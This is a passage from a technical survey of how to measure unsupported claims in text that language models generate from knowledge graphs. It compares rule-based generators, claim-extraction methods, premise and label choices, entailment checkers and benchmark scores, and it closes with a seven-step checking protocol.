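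Model size made a much bigger difference. Kimi K3 found unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of texts from the largest models (more than 100 billion parameters), 1.3% to 2.4% for medium ones and 3.6% to 12.8% for small ones. Each range spans the rates for triples that the model writing the text had classified as true, altered or fictional. The rate of reversed relations varied less, from under 1% for the largest models to just under 3% for the smallest.

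These figures pool texts in four languages, including Upper Sorbian, which has few speakers and which the small models handled very poorly, so the rates for English alone may well be lower. But Kimi K3 gave texts higher scores than the human annotators did. If it misses elaborations, as the judges in the WebNLG benchmark did, the 0.6% for large models is too low.

### Replacing the model with rules

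Another approach keeps the language model out of the final step. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), language-model agents write an ordinary Python program that turns triples into sentences.

The agents work from the graph, without human-written descriptions. One agent makes up at least three test cases for each relation in the graph. Others design the program and write its functions. The system runs the program on the tests and uses a model to check whether each output correctly describes its triples. If any tests fail, another agent decides whether to rewrite particular functions or redesign the whole program. The cycle repeats until every test passes or the agents reach a limit. Lango and Dušek built a separate program for each subject category in WebNLG. The programs average 168 lines and use no language model when they run.

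Six specialists then read the texts that three systems had produced from the same 100 WebNLG graphs. GPT-4.1 agents wrote the program in this comparison.

| Share of texts with | Rule-based program | Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuned BART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major hallucination (an unsupported fact) | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Minor hallucination (such as a misspelt name) | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Omission | 6% | 6% | 25% |
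| Disfluency | 19% | 22% | 20% |
| Repetition | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Llama 3.3 flagged added facts in 2.9% of the program's texts on the full test set.

The comparison also somewhat favors the program. Llama's prompt requested a plain description of the data but included no instruction against adding information. BART is an older model, and Lango and Dušek used the small version. Its 40% is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because human readers found faults in only 13% of T5-large's texts in the WebNLG benchmark, though those were different readers answering different questions.

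How the program's fluency compared with Llama's depended on the data. Human readers found slightly fewer disfluent texts from the program than from Llama, and on WebNLG the judge rated the two about equally grammatical. But on a separate set of factual triples from a 2024 competition, the judge accepted the grammar of 73% of the program's texts, compared with 98% of Llama's. The program had trouble with dates in an unfamiliar format in that set, which sometimes made it crash.

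The program did not consistently omit more than Llama. The human readers found equal numbers of omissions in the two systems' texts, while the judge found slightly more in the program's on the full WebNLG test set (11%, against 8% for Llama). On a set of triples taken from dialogues, the program omitted less (2%, against 6% for Llama).

A bigger limitation is that the program can handle new people and companies, but not relations that were missing from the graph when the agents wrote the program. That is acceptable for a company database with a fixed list of relations, but much less practical for a graph that a language model has extracted from documents, where the next batch may add "stepped down from the board of" alongside "left the board of". Someone would first have to convert such variants to a standard relation, which could strengthen or distort their meaning.

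Errors in rule-based text generators are easy to trace and repair. Lango and Dušek highlighted one word in each of 25 texts and asked two programmers to find the line of code that had produced it. The programmers succeeded every time, taking under ten seconds on average. They also corrected all the omissions that human readers had found, nearly always in less than five minutes each. A faulty rule can cause errors in the text for every triple that uses its relation, but one repair fixes them all.

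The rule-based program is also useful for testing the judge. The 2024 competition supplied a version of its factual triples made false by swapping the names. On that version, Lango and Dušek's judge reported added facts in 21% of Llama's texts, compared with 3% on the originals. The increase looks like Llama correcting the graph from its training data, on a far larger scale than Kochelka and colleagues observed, but at least part of it probably comes from the judge, which was Llama 3.3 itself. The judge's figure for the rule-based program also doubled, from 3.4% to 6.9%, even though that program has no information about which facts are true.

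### Prompts and further training

Better instructions can eliminate some errors. When Priyanka and colleagues only asked GPT-5 mini to generate text from a graph, it sometimes treated the markers that separate the parts of a triple as names of things. From a triple that gave the reference date of the asteroid 66063 1998 RO1, it wrote that something had "originated in 1998". These mistakes stopped with a longer prompt that explained the format.

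All four prompted systems in the benchmark received that longer prompt, which had no instruction to use only the facts in the triples. It described relations as having no direction and included an instruction to express them in the most natural way. Some of Nemotron's nine elaborations may be due to the prompt, and a stricter one might have prevented them, although Llama 4's 1620 shows that a strict instruction doesn't always work.

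He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph to Text Generation with Large Language Models*, tested prompting more systematically, on older and much smaller models. Detailed instructions helped, but carefully selecting the worked examples brought only marginal gains. They measured these effects by similarity to reference texts, so the results don't show whether the models added fewer facts.

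He and colleagues counted the facts a model added after further training. They built a dataset of about 29,000 graphs and texts, and trained Llama 2 7B to put the triples into a natural order before writing, then to mark each part of its text with the number of the triple it was based on. Two annotators compared the trained model's texts with those of the original model on 200 WebNLG graphs.

| Average per text | Llama 2 7B | After training | Human-written reference |
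| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entities not in the graph | 2.81 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| Relations not in the graph | 1.81 | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| Entities left out | 1.95 | 1.27 | 0.08 |
| Relations left out | 1.77 | 1.12 | 0.07 |

The last column is odd, since Priyanka and colleagues chose WebNLG partly because its human-written texts supposedly contain almost nothing beyond the graphs. He and colleagues' annotators found an extra entity in about half of those texts. Either the texts add more than people assume, and a model fine-tuned on them may learn to do the same, or the annotators counted very strictly. If they were strict, the fair baseline for added entities is 0.56 instead of zero, and the training removed about half of the excess over that baseline.

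## Setting up the check: claims, evidence and labels

Before running a checker, evaluators must decide how to divide the text, what to compare each part with, and which verdicts count as failures. Each decision can change the reported rate by tens of percentage points for the same text.

### Choosing the unit

The simplest unit to check is the whole output. Giving each text one verdict takes little work and shows how many texts contain an error, but a text with one unsupported claim gets the same verdict as a text with ten. Sentences are easy to separate automatically, but one sentence can hold several facts, and a sentence like "She joined it in 2015" can't be judged without its context. Self-contained claims avoid both problems, although extracting them can introduce new errors. Triples are an even stricter unit. Bykampadi and colleagues describe the move from short "atomic facts", which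 became popular in 2023, to triples a year later.

Splitting text into smaller claims tends to lower the unsupported rate. With the passage as the premise, "Dell, an experienced engineer, joined Tessio" is unsupported as a single claim, so the rate is 100%. Splitting it into "Dell is an experienced engineer" and "Dell joined Tessio" lowers the rate to 50%, and adding "Tessio exists" and "Dell joined something" lowers it to 25%. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) warns that such trivial claims easily inflate the share that passes.

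There is no obvious point at which to stop splitting a sentence into smaller claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can eventually yield "California exists". They therefore leave claim size out of their evaluation of extraction methods and check whether the original text entails each claim, whether the claims cover everything verifiable, and whether each claim keeps the context it needs.

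### Extracting claims with Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, first splits an answer into sentences. A language model then processes each sentence in three stages, using the question and nearby sentences as context.

1. **Selection.** The model drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them and removes the unverifiable parts of the others. "Dell's bold move to Tessio came in 2015" would lose the word "bold".
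2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for unclear references and for grammar that allows two readings. If readers would probably agree on one meaning, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.
3. **Decomposition.** The model divides the sentence into claims that make sense alone, and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets.

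The brackets are useful when checking a claim against its source. If the claim fails only because of the bracketed words, the error may have come from the extractor.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, using GPT-4o for all four.

| Method | Claims judged | Entailed by the answer | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details kept out |
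| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore misses over 40% of the verifiable details, so a check that relies on it can't detect errors in them. DnD captures the most details, but about 11% of its claims don't follow from the answer. Most of those claims would probably also fail a source check and be wrongly counted as the text generator's errors. Extraction errors alone could therefore raise the measured rate of unsupported claims by up to 11 percentage points with DnD, compared with one point with Claimify.

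GPT-4o also judged entailment in this test, and it disagreed with the researchers on 5 of 80 claims, so the 99% is approximate. Claimify preserved context only slightly better than the other methods. To test this, Metropolitansky and Larson searched the web for evidence on each claim, then on a version with its full context restored, and checked whether the verdict changed. When they used Google, the result was satisfactory for 80.6% of Claimify's claims and about 78% of the other methods' claims.

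Anyone using Claimify should also report how many sentences it discarded as ambiguous, because those sentences are not counted in the rate and their vague wording may well hide unsupported content.

### Checking triples with GraphEval

Sansford and colleagues' GraphEval (2024) uses a language model, Claude 2 in their tests, to convert the generated text into a small graph of triples instead of a list of plain-language claims. An NLI model then compares each triple with the source and estimates the probability that it is inconsistent. If that probability exceeds 0.5 for any triple, GraphEval labels the whole text inconsistent. The language model doesn't process the source, which keeps costs down when the source is long.

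Sansford and colleagues tested three NLI models, with and without this step, on summaries that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracies on consistent and inconsistent texts. GraphEval raised it by 6.2 points on average. On the two collections whose summaries averaged 49 and 63 words, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 11.1 points. Where summaries averaged 18 words, the change ranged from −0.3 to +1.3 points, perhaps because short texts contain few facts to separate and can lose detail in the conversion.

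That loss of detail is a serious drawback for text generated from graphs, because checking triples separately can miss errors in how they fit together, as with "Orvane's founder joined Tessio in Oslo". GraphEval's prompt includes an instruction not to split related information, but a triple still has only three slots. Plain-language claims are therefore the safer default. Triples suit texts that state simple relations, and in those texts they also make it easier to match a failure to a link in the original graph.

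### When splitting helps the checker

Splitting a text doesn't necessarily make the final verdict on it more accurate. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) found that the effect depends on the checker, the text and the splitting method. They compared checking whole texts with checking the parts produced by three splitters. They searched for separate evidence for each part, then combined the results into one verdict per text.

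| Texts | Checker | Balanced accuracy, unsplit | Balanced accuracy, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 to 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 71.1 to 76.8 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3 to 59.0 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 57.9 to 67.3 |

All three splitters hurt MiniCheck on single Wikipedia claims, where it was already fairly accurate. The weaker AlignScore gained slightly from two of them.

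The effect of splitting also depends on the length of the text. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues made texts of one to nine sentences from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, the F1 score fell steadily from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

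Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Shorter claims are easier to judge, but every additional part is another chance for the splitter or the search to go wrong. In their simple model, splitting helps when

**A(short) × (1 − E) > A(long) × (1 − e)**

where A is the checker's accuracy, e is the error rate of one search for the whole text, and E is the combined error rate from splitting and from all the separate searches. Suppose e is 5%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 70% on long texts to 90% on short ones benefits as long as E is below about 26%. A strong checker that improves only from 88% to 90% benefits only if E is below about 7%.

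Splitters' errors included dropped context, vague references, needless fragments and changed meanings. Hu and colleagues fixed some of these by having a model list the errors in a split and then revise it. With the worst-performing splitter, this raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9 to 67.0.

Each part also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) divided 399 complex claims from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the sentences relevant to each part. Splitting the claims significantly improved the verdicts when each part came with its own sentences. Repeating all the evidence after every part didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. Some of the tests supplied the correct verdict on each part, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

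Cost is another consideration. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy from splitting, at two to four times the cost.

These results apply to checks that give one verdict per text. Measuring a rate per claim still requires splitting the text, but the splitting should stop once each claim states one complete fact.

### Choosing the premise

Suppose a system retrieves the whole passage, then writes four claims about Mara Dell and cites only the second sentence. The collection also contains a news item about Tessio making Dell its chief executive in 2019, but the software never added that fact to the graph.

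| Claim | The graph | Cited sentence | Retrieved passage | Whole collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tessio moved its head office to Oslo in 2018 | unsupported | supported | supported | supported |
| Mara Dell joined Tessio in 2015 | unsupported | unsupported | supported | supported |
| Tessio made Mara Dell chief executive in 2019 | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | supported |
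| Mara Dell joined Tessio in Oslo | supported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Unsupported-claim rate | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The second claim fails against the cited sentence because that sentence refers to the person only as "she". Some evaluators would let the checker use the previous sentence to resolve the pronoun, which would lower the rate for that premise to 50%. Evaluators need to write down that decision as well.

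The graph is the right premise for testing the writing step alone. *VArify* (2026) presents a tool for checking graph-based answers about food science, and it distinguishes between verifying that the answer follows from the retrieved facts, that the system retrieved the right facts, and that the graph is correct. Checking an answer against the graph covers only the first of these.

Readers check an answer against the passage it cites, so that passage is the natural premise for testing citations. However, it is a poor guide to everything the model relied on. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) studies systems that move through a graph to find an answer, and reports that the entities they cite are often necessary but not sufficient for an accurate answer, which can also depend on parts of the graph that the system visited but didn't cite.

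*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025), a benchmark for systems that retrieve from graphs, defines faithfulness as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved context supports. Checking against this context is convenient because the system already has the text. However, in GraphRAG the retrieved context consists of reports that a model wrote, so a claim that repeats an error in a report would pass. To test whether the sources support a claim, the evaluator has to check it against the original documents behind those reports.

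Checking a claim against the whole collection comes closest to testing whether the source supports it, but the collection is also the hardest premise to use. If a search finds nothing, the evidence may be missing or the search may have failed. The search can also find the wrong evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "Miller has been described as an architect", extracted from a sentence that described Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. An article about a building architect named Miller would support that claim. Documents about the other Mara Dell, the baker in Ghent, could mislead a search in the same way.

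A sensible compromise is to check claims against the original passages behind the retrieved context, then search the rest of the collection for evidence supporting any that fail. The first step shows whether the system had the evidence, and the second shows whether it exists elsewhere in the collection. Citations need a separate check against the cited passage.

### Strict entailment or absence of contradiction

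A strict rule passes only entailed claims, while a looser rule passes every claim the premise doesn't contradict. The looser rule makes some sense when the premise is known to be incomplete, and it flags only errors that contradict the evidence. But it lets through most unsupported elaborations, because the source usually contains nothing that contradicts an invented detail.

An audit of medical citations shows how much the rule matters. For *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) built a knowledge graph about six rare neuromuscular diseases from medical abstracts, reference works and guidelines. GPT-4.1 used the graph to answer 36 clinical scenarios, citing papers in the PubMed database. The researchers then sampled 200 pairs of claims and cited papers, at most five per paper, and had GPT-4.1 compare each claim with the paper's abstract.

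| Label | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailed | 106 | 53% |
| Neutral | 92 | 46% |
| Contradicted | 2 | 1% |

In the same verdicts, the judge found support for 53% of the claims and contradiction for 1%. The paper's summary nevertheless reports "99% claim-support agreement", which counts every claim that was not contradicted. Ahmed and colleagues also compare their 1% with published rates of 18% to 50% for fabricated citations and unsupported claims in other AI-written medical text. The closer comparison is the 47% of claims that were not entailed, which is near the top of that range.

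The 47% is not a rate of invented facts either, because many of the neutral claims cite reviews and guidelines, whose abstracts often describe what the paper covers without giving its findings. The system gives its highest evidence rating to facts from curated sources and guidelines, yet the judge marked none of the seven claims with that rating as entailed. It marked 67% of claims with the lowest rating as entailed, and many of these cite studies that report specific results in their abstracts. The full papers would probably support some of the neutral claims, but nobody checked how many.

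Other neutral claims had the wrong citation. For a claim about the prognosis of Guillain-Barré syndrome, the cited paper was about a different disease, myasthenia gravis affecting the eyes. A neurologist had separately flagged the same paper as irrelevant. This citation passes under the looser rule, and so would almost any random citation, since a paper on another subject rarely contradicts the claim. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a paper for every claim, 79% of the papers it cited were real but came from unrelated fields. Most of those citations would presumably also pass under the looser rule.

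One of the two contradictions shows how a claim's label depends on the text used as the premise. The answer stated that symptoms peak within two to four weeks, which is correct for Guillain-Barré syndrome, but cited a review of a related disease that develops over eight weeks or more. The cited abstract contradicts the claim, but the whole collection might support it.

The audit has two further limits. Its only judge was GPT-4.1, which had also written the answers. And it covers only claims with a citation attached, which were about 37% of the claims in the answers. Ahmed and colleagues regard the uncited claims as traceable too, because the system stores all the evidence it gave the model. But the prompt encouraged the model to add its own clinical knowledge, so some uncited claims may have no basis in that evidence.

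### Partial support and conflicting sources

Splitting text into single claims removes most but not all cases of partial support. "Dell joined Tessio in early 2015" is a single claim, but it counts as not supported because the passage gives only the year. Hu and colleagues likewise merged "partially supported" with "not supported" in their Wikipedia data, while Bykampadi and colleagues grouped partial support with full support in their human review. Readers can't compare two rates without knowing how each study counted partial support.

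Leaving claims with several parts whole is risky, even under a strict rule. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system tended to accept such claims on partial evidence.

The method for combining verdicts can have the same effect. Hu and colleagues combined the scores for a text's parts using the harmonic mean, because a single mistaken low score would otherwise fail the whole text. But if four parts score 0.95 and a fifth scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.54, just above their threshold of 0.5. The text passes even though one part probably has no support. A check that measures the share of texts with at least one unsupported claim has to fail a text if any part fails, and a person should recheck the failures.

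Claims on which sources conflict need their own label. If one document dates Orvane's founding to 2009 and another to 2008, the collection both supports and contradicts "Dell founded Orvane in 2009". Accepting any claim that one document supports would hide the disagreement. But if a single contradiction were enough to reject a claim, one outdated page could cause a rejection even when every other document supports the claim. It is better to count these claims separately and report the support rate with and without them.

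*QuanTemp* (2024), a fact-checking dataset of claims about numbers, has a "conflicting" label, and splitting claims helped most in that category. The paper attributes this to better evidence for partly correct claims, which suggests that the label covers those as well as disagreements between sources. Someone measuring support should label the two cases separately.

Some researchers replace the single "unsupported" label with types of error, such as a wrong entity or reversed cause and effect. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models, including GPT-5, assigned these types poorly, with balanced accuracy no higher than 65%. It is therefore safer to decide first whether each claim is supported, then sort only the unsupported claims by type.

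### A protocol to adopt

1. **Fix the rules first.** Before seeing any results, write down the premise, the labels, which labels count as failures, and what outside knowledge is allowed, such as simple arithmetic or the country a city is in.
2. **Extract the claims.** Write each claim so that it makes sense alone and states one complete fact, including its dates and conditions. Keep words such as "before" and "because" with the facts they connect, and don't add trivial claims.
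3. **Check the extraction.** Compare each claim with the sentence it came from and correct anything the extractor added or dropped. Count the sentences set aside as ambiguous or unverifiable.
4. **Find the evidence.** Start with the original passages behind the retrieved context. If they don't support the claim, search the rest of the collection, and record where any support came from.
5. **Assign a label.** Use "entailed", "neutral", "contradicted" or "conflicting". For every claim that isn't entailed, mark the words that fail, and have a second person label a sample of all the claims.
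6. **Check citations separately.** Compare each cited claim with the passage it cites, and count the claims that have no citation.
7. **Report the counts.** Give the number of claims under each label as well as the final rate, and state who or what judged them. Also give the share of texts with at least one unsupported claim.

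## How entailment checkers decide, and what they miss

Labelling thousands of claims by hand is rarely practical, so evaluators usually use an automatic checker. One common kind is the NLI classifier, a small model that takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction that add up to 1.

A rule then turns the probabilities into a verdict. Some evaluators accept a claim if entailment is the most likely of the three labels, while others require its probability to reach a threshold such as 0.5. With probabilities of 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction, the claim passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

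### Checking text against triples

NLI classifiers work on sentences, so a triple has to become a sentence first. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, did this with a simple template for each relation. They then used RoBERTa, a classifier already trained on general NLI data. To find omissions, they tested whether the generated text entailed each fact. To find hallucinations, they tested whether all the facts together entailed the text. A test passed if entailment was the most likely label.

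Their example pairs the triples (Blue Spice, eat type, pub) and (Blue Spice, area, riverside) with the generated sentence "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sentence | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| The sentence | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passed |
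| Both facts | The sentence | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Hallucination |

Both failures are correct, because the sentence leaves out the pub and adds the children. But the classifier labeled both pairs as contradictions, whereas a careful annotator would label them neutral, since the sentence doesn't rule out a pub and the facts don't rule out children. This error doesn't affect Dušek and Kasner's verdicts, which depend only on whether entailment gets the highest score. It would matter to anyone who reported contradicted and neutral claims separately.

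On E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with a hand-written checking script about whether a text contained any error in 93.3% of cases. Agreement fell to 91.1% when the method also had to tell omissions from hallucinations. On the more varied WebNLG texts, its accuracy against crowdsourced ratings was a little over 75%.

Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 disagreements between their method and the reference labels in each dataset, and judged the method right in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. Its true accuracy is therefore probably higher than the measured one, although they didn't look for errors that the method and the labels shared.

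The method depends heavily on the templates. When Dušek and Kasner replaced the specific E2E templates with a single general one ("The area of Blue Spice is riverside"), agreement on whether there was any error fell from 93.3% to 87.4%. One automatically chosen WebNLG template turned nationality into "X was Y", which works for "French" but not for "United States". A graph extracted by a language model may have hundreds of relation names, and nobody will write a good template for each. Checking against the original passages requires no templates, since the passages are already text.

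Varied wording also makes the task harder. Measured against expert labels, the method was 97.8% accurate on one system's restaurant descriptions but only 70.0% on descriptions that people wrote. Part of that gap came from one unreliable attribute, and ignoring it raised accuracy to 76.5%.

### Long sources and the best chunk

A source document is often too long for a small classifier to process at once. *FactCG* follows two earlier checkers in how it handles this: AlignScore, whose training data recast several language tasks as NLI, and MiniCheck, whose training data are largely synthetic. The software cuts the document at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 400 to 550 tokens, scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score:

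**score(claim) = highest probability of support from any one chunk**

The claim passes if this score reaches the threshold.

This works only when one chunk holds all the evidence. Suppose the cut falls after the first sentence of the Dell passage and the claim is "Orvane's founder joined Tessio". The first chunk identifies the founder but doesn't mention Tessio. In the second, an unnamed "she" joins Tessio. Neither chunk entails the claim, so both scores are low and the checker rejects the claim even though the passage supports it. Lowering the threshold would let this claim through, along with claims that have only half the necessary evidence. Overlapping chunks would help here, but not when the two facts are pages apart.

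Keeping only the best score also ignores every other chunk. If an early chunk dates Tessio's move to 2017 and a later one corrects this to 2018, "Tessio moved in 2017" still passes.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, try to fix both problems. Their system, HallDetect, has a language model split the text into claims. It then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping windows, from the whole document down to short passages. An NLI classifier compares each claim with every window:

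**score(claim) = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability**

The two probabilities can come from different windows, so the correction to 2018 would count against the claim. A neutral claim scores near zero because no window clearly supports or contradicts it. HallDetect flags the whole text if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise, it flags the text if the geometric mean of the scores is below 0.5.

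The formula penalizes contradictions more than additions. Suppose four claims score 0.95 and a fifth is an unsupported detail with an entailment probability of 0.07 and a contradiction probability of 0.02, giving a score of 0.05. The final result is 0.47, so the text passes.

On news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the faulty texts, depending on which language model split them into claims. The same classifier applied to whole summaries caught only 52%. But only 58% to 64% of HallDetect's flags were right, compared with 83% for the whole-summary check. On dialogue summaries, about four in five flags were wrong. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of splitting the text from that of using several window sizes, and they didn't test HallDetect against MiniCheck. The main problem they found was that pronouns separated from the names they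 refer to produced false contradictions.

### Training a checker to combine facts

Putting all the evidence in one chunk doesn't help if the classifier can't combine it. *FactCG* traces part of this weakness to the training data. By GPT-4o's count, 71% of the supported claims in one of MiniCheck's synthetic training sets needed only one link between entities. The share was 43% to 51% in answers, summaries and data descriptions written by language models.

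FactCG's training data therefore include claims that GPT-4o writes from document graphs. Each claim covers a chain of three or four links. The document and the claim form a supported example. To make an unsupported one, GPT-4o removes one link from the document and leaves the claim unchanged.

The labels can be wrong if GPT-4o extracts a false link or if the document states the removed fact a second time, but they aren't affected by the kinds of error a judge tends to miss. This method produced 2,068 examples. Another 14,646 came from existing question sets in which each answer depends on several facts.

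The resulting checker, FactCG, averaged 77.2% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether documents support claims. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. GPT-4o averaged 75.9%, the best version of MiniCheck 75.5% and AlignScore 72.5%. FactCG's underlying model scored about three points lower when trained without the new examples.

The paper also tests whether the checkers' verdicts depend on the evidence, using Wikipedia claims that need at least two sentences of support. For each claim, the researchers removed at least one sentence from every set of evidence that was sufficient to support it. A good checker should accept the claim before the removal and reject it afterwards. The third column below comes from dividing the two scores the paper reports.

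| Checker | Average on LLM-AggreFact | Claims accepted with full evidence | Accepted claims later rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 72.5% | 76% | 18% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 74.4% | 71% | 34% |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 74.1% | 70% | 38% |
| FactCG (RoBERTa) | 75.4% | 45% | 54% |
| FactCG (DeBERTa) | 77.2% | 76% | 45% |

FactCG's DeBERTa version improves on MiniCheck, but it still accepts 55% of the claims it had accepted before the supporting evidence was removed from the document. The RoBERTa version appears to do better, rejecting 54%, but it accepted fewer than half of the claims when all the evidence was present. A checker that rejects more claims in general will tend to look more sensitive to missing evidence.

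### Prompted judges and guided reasoning

General-purpose language models can also act as checkers. They can handle longer documents than small classifiers can, and evaluators can include their own rules in the prompt, such as which outside knowledge to allow. Evaluators usually give the model the source and the claim and request a verdict, with no instructions on how to reach it.

*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) tested a more detailed prompt. The model splits the claim into smaller ones. For each smaller claim, it looks for a source passage that supports or contradicts it, then labels the claim entailed, contradicted or neutral. The full claim counts as supported only if every part is entailed. The model does all of this in one response, without separate components for each step.

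Across three datasets, the prompt raised the accuracy of four reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering) by an average of 3.8 points. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 73.2% to 80.2% on ClaimVerify, a set of claims from AI search engines. Four non-reasoning models gained about 1.9 points on average, but all four did worse on dialogue summaries, where Qwen-Plus lost 7.2 points.

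Eliav and colleagues then added the instructions one at a time, using 100 examples from each dataset. The figures are averages over all eight models.

| Instructions | ClaimVerify | LFQA (long answers) | TofuEval (dialogue summaries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 71.0% | 82.6% | 68.8% |
| Split the claim | 71.1% | 80.5% | 68.3% |
| Also use three labels | 73.1% | 79.5% | 72.3% |
| Also find the evidence | 74.5% | 83.1% | 71.6% |

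Splitting alone didn't help, in line with Hu and colleagues' mixed results. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model distinguish neutral from contradicted and find a specific passage. A manual review of 40 claims supports this. With the plain prompt, two reasoning models found the right passage, or recognised that there was none, for about 70% of the parts. With the longer prompt, they did so for 97% to 98%.

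These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may already check claims this way without being told to. The prompt also makes responses longer and more expensive, but the passages it produces are useful to a person auditing the verdicts.

### The best current scores

By mid-November 2026, the five best published systems on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard were all decision models, which output a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Their averages ranged from 78.5% to 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for a commercial system that combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model. The best single system, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45%. The two are effectively tied, since the 95% interval for GauntletScore is 78.5% to 80.5%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they have released its prediction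 for each of the 29,320 test claims, so others can check the score.

FactCG had reached 77.2% by January 2025, so progress on this benchmark has been slow. That comparison slightly understates the improvement, because the FactCG team tuned the threshold separately for each dataset. The tuning probably explains why its DeBERTa version scores 73.8% on news summaries in the paper but 70.1% on the leaderboard. Differences between papers can be much larger. Eliav and colleagues report 55.6% accuracy for MiniCheck on LFQA, while *FactCG* reports 84% to 86% for its own versions on a dataset of the same name. The two papers use different selections of claims and different measures, so their figures should not be ranked together.

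Scores also differ widely between datasets, which the average does not show. GauntletScore reached 91% on one set of reasoning steps but only 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. The leading published systems all scored between 59% and 61% there. Since these very different checkers all do little better than chance on ExpertQA, its labels or the supplied evidence may be part of the problem.

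The two rates that balanced accuracy averages are more informative than the average itself for measuring unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with its three component models on 2,992 of the test claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
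| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Decision model A and the general-purpose model are only a point apart in balanced accuracy, but A misses about 32% of unsupported claims. The general-purpose model misses about 20%, but wrongly rejects twice as many supported claims as A. The two models would therefore give quite different unsupported-claim rates for the same texts.

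Long summaries that are mostly correct are especially hard to check. Among the benchmark's multi-sentence news summaries, decision model A caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries and GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore got 15 summaries right that A got wrong, and checking one sentence at a time made the difference in eight of them. This is a good reason to extract claims before checking them, though AI agents classified these errors and nobody checked the classifications.

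### Unsupported details

A checker can do well on a benchmark and still miss the error that matters most in a particular project. The judges in the WebNLG benchmark, for example, caught only one of twelve unsupported elaborations. Williams (2026) found a similar weakness in *Faithful by Design*, in a small NLI classifier used on summaries of clinical trials.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the registry records of 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Williams used the record as the premise and each sentence of a summary as a hypothesis, then averaged the entailment probabilities. One annotator also rated 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and next lowest on factual accuracy, with 2.29.

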